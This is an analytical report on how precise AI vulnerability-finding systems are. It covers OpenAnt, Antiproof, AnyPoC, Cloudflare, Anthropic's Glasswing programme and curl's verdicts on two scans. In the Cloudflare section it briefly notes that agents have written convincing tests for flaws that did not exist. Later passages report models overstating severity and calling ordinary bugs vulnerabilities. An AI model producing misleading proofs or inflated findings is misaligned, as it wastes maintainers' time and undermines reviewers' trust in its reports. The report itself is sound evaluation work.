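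The critic's retention rate is also unknown, because OpenAnt never tests the candidates that its critic rejects. Running the same tests on a sample of them would have given a rough estimate. The critic also reviews code that the earlier model considered safe, so its pass is partly another search, like RFCAudit's self-criticism, and some of the 190 may not come from the 376.

OpenAnt's tests work best when an attack consists of sending the right input. They reproduced 16 of 18 flaws involving access to files, but only 2 of 6 that would exhaust a service's resources. Korda and Evron say that race conditions, attacks across several connected services, and flaws that need a complex environment are also hard to reproduce. Each test is limited to 120 seconds and 512 MB of memory, which probably adds to the difficulty. A team that discarded every finding its tests failed to reproduce would lose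 a disproportionate share of these flaws.

### Antiproof: ordinary code gives the verdict

*Antiproof*, published in July, describes a system in which language models don't make the final decision about a candidate vulnerability. Models wrote the 32 static detectors that produce the candidates, and refined them to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible. The detectors found 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, while Claude Code and Codex found between 37 and 39 when searching directly. Antiproof's developers had studied more than 400 CVE reports from the projects they evaluated, which may have helped. The detectors also produced 32,705 candidates on those targets, about 500 for every known flaw they found, so later checks had to provide nearly all the precision.

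Antiproof requires two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability must crash an instrumented copy of the program by breaking the security rule in question. A proof of exploitability must give an attacker a new ability in a realistic installation, such as reading a protected file. To check this, a small program hides a random secret in the installation and later tests whether the proof revealed it. A language model writes the proof but can't change the verdict, and people review the checking programs and the installations.

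On 50 widely used projects, the detectors flagged 17,574 candidate vulnerabilities. From these, Antiproof obtained 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. The developers selected 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVE entries when they wrote the paper. They don't say how many of the 100 the review confirmed, so the precision of the automatic verdicts is unknown.

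The share of proofs of vulnerability that led to a proof of exploitability varied widely between projects. It was 49 of 56 in vLLM, which runs language models, but only 3 of 180 in the FreeBSD operating system. Most of the FreeBSD errors may be harmless in practice, or attacks on an operating system may be harder to write. The counts don't show which, because, as the paper points out, a rejected proof shows only that this particular proof failed.

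Antiproof can't yet test for cross-site scripting, although XBOW had an automatic check for it in 2025. Systems that depend on special hardware or an outside login service are hard to imitate, and a flaw whose harm doesn't match any existing check needs a new check. Dolan-Gavitt mentions related limits at XBOW, where flaws in a program's business rules are hard to check automatically because doing so requires knowing who should be allowed to do what.

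### How much credit the critic deserves

For memory errors, precision comes mostly from the detector. The 112 confirmed Firefox bugs are evidence that AddressSanitizer works and that the generator can write good tests, but they provide little evidence about a second model's judgment. In Antiproof, models may rank or discard candidates and help vet the test environments, but ordinary code checks whether each proof succeeds.

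AnyPoC's results suggest a larger role for a critic that reads. On average, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections before any proof existed. Another 21% came when the second agent tried to write a proof and gave up, and about 7% came from the checker. These shares don't measure each part's contribution, because the analyser goes first and its share includes false reports that a later step would also have caught.

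Zhao and colleagues also ran AnyPoC without the analyser, but only on the true reports. With Opus 4.5, it produced 65 valid proofs, compared with 62 in the main test. The analyser therefore seems to have wrongly rejected few real bugs, and most of the misses probably happened because proofs were hard to write. Nobody knows how many more false reports would have got through without the analyser. To find out, researchers would need to test reading alone, running alone, both and neither on the same candidates, much as Moutesidis did with a verifier model and fixed rules.

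A critic could contribute a lot when no mechanical detector exists for a flaw, but these experiments don't measure how much. Its most distinctive job is to judge whether a successful test shows a real flaw, by checking that the test ran the real program under settings people use and assumed an attacker who could exist. With AddressSanitizer, Mozilla had fewer than 15 mistakes of this kind left for a critic to catch. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the general agents had no separate checker and left more than 80 each.

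## Records of deployed systems and checks by outsiders

Companies that run these systems on real software handle far more candidate vulnerabilities than any experiment does, and Cloudflare and Anthropic have published counts of how many survive each step. A maintainer who received some of Anthropic's reports and a company that tracks those reports have also published counts, which look much worse, largely because the sources disagree about what to count.

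### Cloudflare's counts

Cloudflare gave lifetime totals for its system in June 2026.

| Step | Change | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery harness proposes candidates | | 20,799 |
| Validation | −8,742 | 12,057 |
| Another harness adds its findings | +1,784 | 13,841 |
| An agent merges duplicates | −5,442 | 8,399 |
| A judge sets aside misrouted and low-risk findings | −1,154 | 7,245 |

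The remaining 7,245 findings went to engineering teams. Cloudflare says the process cuts the number of candidates by about 65%, from 20,799 to 7,245. That figure leaves out the 1,784 findings that were added midway.

In validation, the critic kept 12,057 candidates, about 58% of the total. The harness's precision is the share of those that are real, which somebody other than the critic has to check. A more lenient critic would have kept more candidates, probably with lower precision. Cloudflare requires a working test for every confirmed finding, which is better support than the critic's verdict alone, but agents in other studies have written convincing tests for flaws that didn't exist.

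The 8,742 candidates that dropped out at validation include duplicates, bugs that Cloudflare deliberately handled elsewhere, and plausible findings that a person still had to reproduce, so not all of them were false. Cloudflare puts the critic's rejection rate at 11%. If that rate applies to all 20,799 candidates, the critic rejected about 2,300, and roughly 6,500 of those that dropped out were neither confirmed nor rejected.

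In the second system, 83% of the findings that dropped out were duplicates. Merging duplicates saves engineers a great deal of reading but does little for precision, because a duplicate of a real flaw is also real. Even the 1,154 findings that dropped out in the last step include some real flaws, such as those filed against the wrong repository. Those findings and the critic's rejections together account for less than a quarter of the drop from 20,799 to 7,245.

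The engineering teams review each finding and decide whether to fix it, so they could supply the missing precision figure. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 7,245 findings they accepted or disputed. In May, Anthropic relayed that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company gave the rate.

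### What a falling rejection rate can mean

The share of candidates that Cloudflare's critic rejected fell from 40% to 11%, while the share that survived rose from 35% to 58%. Cloudflare credits the Recon stage, which had started giving the hunters better information about the code. An improved generator is a plausible explanation, but a critic that had become too lenient would also reject fewer candidates.

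With the symbols used earlier, the share of candidates that a critic rejects is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The rate falls if more of the candidates are real or if the critic lets more false ones through. The next table shows how much these two explanations can differ. Its rates are invented, and the critic keeps 95% of real candidates in every row.

| | Candidates that are real | False pass rate | Candidates rejected | Precision afterwards |
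|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 53% | 20% | 40% | 84% |
| Better generator, same critic | 92% | 20% | 11% | 98% |
| Same generator, more lenient critic | 53% | 82% | 11% | 57% |

The rejection rate can't distinguish a system with 98% precision from one with 57%. To tell them apart, people would have to check a sample of the findings that weren't rejected.

If Cloudflare's explanation is right, the critic also has much less left to do. Of every 100 candidates in the middle row, it would reject about six false ones and five real ones, which would raise precision by only six percentage points. Galea Curmi and Wilde found something similar when strong models judged their own candidates. A team whose generator has improved this much should check whether its critic is still worth running on every candidate.

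#### Why Cloudflare claims no false-negative rate

Cloudflare declines to say what share of real vulnerabilities its system misses, arguing that any recall figure would be "entirely speculative" without a full list of a codebase's bugs.

That is reasonable for the whole system's recall, but reviewers could still estimate the critic's retention rate by checking a random sample of the candidates it rejected. Cloudflare reports no such check.

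Cloudflare's main measure of success is how few unconfirmed findings reach people. A critic that rejected everything would score perfectly, so this measure can't be used to detect when the critic has become too strict. Some of the critic's verdicts may also rest on incomplete tests. Agents had asked people for missing tools, machines or configuration files 25,472 times, and Cloudflare says these requests often come from a validator trying to confirm a proof of concept.

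### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help organisations that maintain critical software find flaws with Mythos Preview before attackers could use similar models. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to the model and separately scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. People outside the company have reviewed some of the open source findings, so Anthropic can report a figure closer to precision than Cloudflare can.

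By 22 May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from open source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, with limited help from Anthropic staff, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They reproduced each issue and gave it their own severity rating.

| Reviewers' verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
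| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The top two rows add up to 90.6%, the share Anthropic reports as true positives. That is far above the 4% that David and colleagues measured with GPT-4 in 2023, even allowing for the different code and standards.

Anthropic projected that the 6,202 candidates would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unreviewed candidates were as likely to be confirmed as high or critical as the 1,752 that the firms reviewed. Anthropic doesn't describe the reviewed set as a random sample. If reviewers began with the clearest reports, or with projects that were easy to build and test, a smaller share of the rest would be confirmed. The review also covered none of the 16,817 candidates that Mythos Preview rated medium or low.

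#### The figures for November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the programme, which by 2 November covered findings from several Claude models and all levels of severity.

| Count on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
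| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The true positive rate had risen to 94.2%, but it is not directly comparable with the May rate, which covered only candidates rated high or critical. The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and the backlog was growing quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), dated 8 October, reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Over the following 25 days, candidates increased by almost 9,000 and reviews by a few hundred.

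Anthropic defines true positives broadly, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or are in code that the program doesn't normally reach. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns what the maintainers think only later, if at all. It adds that the firms can be wrong, and that the number of patches is a more reliable but slow measure of impact.

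#### How much of this is due to the critic

In the setup Carlini and colleagues described, a new instance of the model judges each report before people see it. The 94.2% figure therefore describes the generator, its tests and the critic together. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports the critic rejected or what the precision would be without it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced" before any triage, but it is unclear whether the total includes reports the critic rejected.

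The tests may account for much of this success. About two thirds of the CVE entries on the dashboard concern memory errors, many of which AddressSanitizer can confirm without a critic, as it did for the 112 Firefox reports. However, the published entries may not be typical of all 6,009 confirmed findings.

### Two scans of curl

The curl project has published its verdicts on two of Anthropic's scans. The first used Mythos Preview, and the project received the report on 6 May 2026. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the promised access to the model never came through, so someone who already had access ran the scan and sent the report.

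The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to a note on its method, several agents read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked every candidate against the source before recording it. The five had therefore passed a form of critic, but that critic ran in the same session that directed the search.

Curl's security team spent several hours on the five reports. It accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as just a bug. It called the other three false positives because curl's documentation already describes the reported shortcomings.

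One out of five is a precision of 20%, but with such a small sample, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model was good at finding bugs but much worse at identifying which ones threatened security.

Curl is an unusually hard target. Its developers have tested and audited it for decades, so less of its suspicious-looking code is actually vulnerable, which lowers precision. Memory detectors also can't confirm most of the remaining flaws, so a critic has to know what curl's developers promise its users. The May scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them, according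 to Stenberg's blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

#### Forty-five reports in one email

The second scan came from a free service that Anthropic opened to important open source projects in October. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as a fast track in which projects that sign up receive reports straight from the models, without the human review that Anthropic's other reports usually get. Curl's verdicts therefore give a rare view of the models' output without human filtering.

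This is the scan mentioned near the beginning, in which curl accepted 5 of 45 reported vulnerabilities and classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three of the remaining four weren't bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that the fix proposed in the last report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The reports came with reproducers, which are tests that trigger the reported behaviour, so this one presumably had a test that seemed to support it.

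The scanner listed 23 ordinary bugs separately from the vulnerabilities it reported, but its classification differed greatly from curl's. The curl project judged some 80% of the reported vulnerabilities to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received earlier in the year. Part of the gap arose because the project had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now dismisses far-fetched cases that it might once have accepted.

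Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but, when describing bugs, "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Volunteers and staff worked through all 45 reports within two weeks, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. He is considering whether curl should stay in the programme if later findings are as trivial.

#### What the scans missed

Other people kept finding vulnerabilities in curl after the May scan. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, with half the release cycle still to go. Only one of them came from the Mythos scan. Some of the others may have been in code that changed after the scan, but probably not all of them were.

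A clearer example came in August, when Stenberg wrote on the 24th that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on curl. By the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from AISLE, and the effort led to six CVE entries, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort's company sells a competing product and advertises the result, but Stenberg had publicly posted the empty lists before AISLE reported anything.

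When a system reports no vulnerabilities in flawed code, the generator may have missed the flaws or the critic may have rejected them. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a record of rejected candidates.

### VulnCheck's reading of Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Before a finding becomes public, its entry shows little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed.

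Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has counted the entries several times. VulnCheck gains customers when companies feel they need an independent guide to such claims, so it isn't neutral, but anybody can repeat most of the counting. The September count is in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November count is in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

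| Ledger entries | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,670 |

The November article also reports 1,654 duplicates. Garrity argued in September that a ledger with more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones casts doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn when its hash is no longer active. The finding may have been wrong, or it may have duplicated a known issue. In some cases Anthropic had only edited the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry for the same bug, so the old entry counts as withdrawn even if the vulnerability is real.

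Withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger in September, and the outside firms had rejected about the same share of the findings they reviewed. The two groups differ, because the ledger includes many findings that no firm had checked. But even if every withdrawn entry was false, the withdrawal rate is little evidence of a contradiction.

VulnCheck takes the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 as confirmation that other people were finding the bugs first while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Anthropic, however, defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to describe the same bug as another of its own findings. It says it discovered many of these among findings it had already reported, and lowered several of its totals in November as a result. That suggests poor deduplication, which wastes maintainers' time, but it doesn't show that the bugs weren't real.

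A low number of fixes can also reflect a lack of time rather than bad findings. People have to review each finding, write the report, understand the problem and prepare a patch, all alongside other work. In May, Anthropic said several maintainers were short of time and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings reported to them. Some of the rest will turn out to be wrong or too trivial to fix, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many.

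Garrity's claims about the bookkeeping are better supported. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. In November, the figures were 629 and 217. Outsiders checking the programme's success can't reconcile the two records.

Delays have also made some correct findings useless. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had earlier pointed to an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic's report. A firm that reproduced such a finding on the old code would correctly confirm it, even though the maintainer had nothing left to fix.

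On 9 November, VulnCheck reported that curl had accepted six of the first 34 published reports from the curl scan and had yet to decide on nine. Nine days later, Stenberg put the total at five out of 45, so the project had either reversed its decision on one report or counted differently.

### Disagreements about severity

Severity determines which findings people read first. The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings on the ledger.

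| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of the findings. Most of these were the 1,079 findings that both rated high. The firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (56%). When they disagreed with Claude, the firms chose a lower rating three times as often as a higher one.

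The agreement is also much higher than in May. Of the real bugs that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers put 69% in those two categories. In the November table, the firms did so for 96%. Newer models or better instructions may explain some of the improvement, but so may the choice of findings. The table covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises high and critical ones when it decides what to report. A finding that Claude rated high and a firm reduced to low is less likely to reach the ledger, so the table probably leaves out many disagreements. Agreement would also look better if the firms saw Claude's rating before choosing their own.

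Maintainers gave much lower severity ratings than Claude did. Among the ledger entries rated by both, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. At least 40% of these entries must therefore have a high or critical rating from Claude and a lower one from the maintainer. Garrity doesn't say how many findings this covers. The entries may also not resemble the rest, because maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory.

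Both comparisons can be accurate, since they cover different findings and different judges. Anthropic attributes the maintainers' disagreement with Claude to their projects' own rules, which Claude can't see when it assigns a rating. For example, a crash may be critical in a public web server but minor in a tool that people run only on their own files. Anthropic says the outside firms also take this context into account, yet in its table their ratings are far closer to Claude's than the maintainers' ratings are in Garrity's comparison. Either the firms know less about each project than its maintainers do, or the two sets of findings are very different.

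Maintainers have biases too. They may underrate a flaw in their own work, or prefer a rating that lets them fix it later. But they usually know best how people use the software. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it will generally defer to them on severity, with exceptions such as evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Claude and the curl project disagreed little about severity in curl's second scan. Claude rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium. The project accepted five findings and changed only one of their ratings, lowering the medium one. The disagreement was mainly over whether the low-severity findings were vulnerabilities at all.

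### One set of findings, several precisions

Curl's verdicts are detailed enough to show how much the standard changes the result.

| A finding counts if it is | May scan (5 findings) | November scan (45 findings) |
|---|---|---|
| A real bug | 2 (40%) | 41 (91%) |
| A vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| A high or critical vulnerability | 0 | 0 |

By the loosest standard, the November scan's rate was almost as high as Anthropic's 94.2%. Anthropic's and curl's accounts of that kind of scan are therefore compatible. The models mostly find real faults, but in a mature project few of those faults are vulnerabilities. Curl's 11% and Anthropic's 94.2% are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

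The May scan shows that "a real bug" has no fixed meaning. SecurityWeek describes the three findings that curl called false positives as known issues that appear in the official documentation. If the code behaves that way, a reviewer at one of Anthropic's firms could reasonably have marked them as true positives that the maintainer won't fix. The scan's precision would then be 100% by Anthropic's definition and 20% by curl's, even if both agreed about what the code does.

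Whether an attacker can reach a flaw is a separate question, and operators differ in who answers it. Cloudflare has a second model look up how the company runs the software, and the company can check the model's answer because it runs the service itself. Anthropic scans other people's projects, where a library may have thousands of users with different configurations. An attacker may be able to reach a flaw in one product but not in another, so the model, the firm and the maintainer can give different answers without misreading the code.

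Asking a critic whether a vulnerability is real is therefore often too vague. A better question is whether it counts as a vulnerability by the project's own standard, which depends on the behaviour the documentation promises, the attackers the maintainers worry about and the harms they would issue an advisory for. Only the maintainers know some of this, but some is written down. The three documented shortcomings in curl were in its public documentation, where a critic could have looked them up before anyone on the security team had to.
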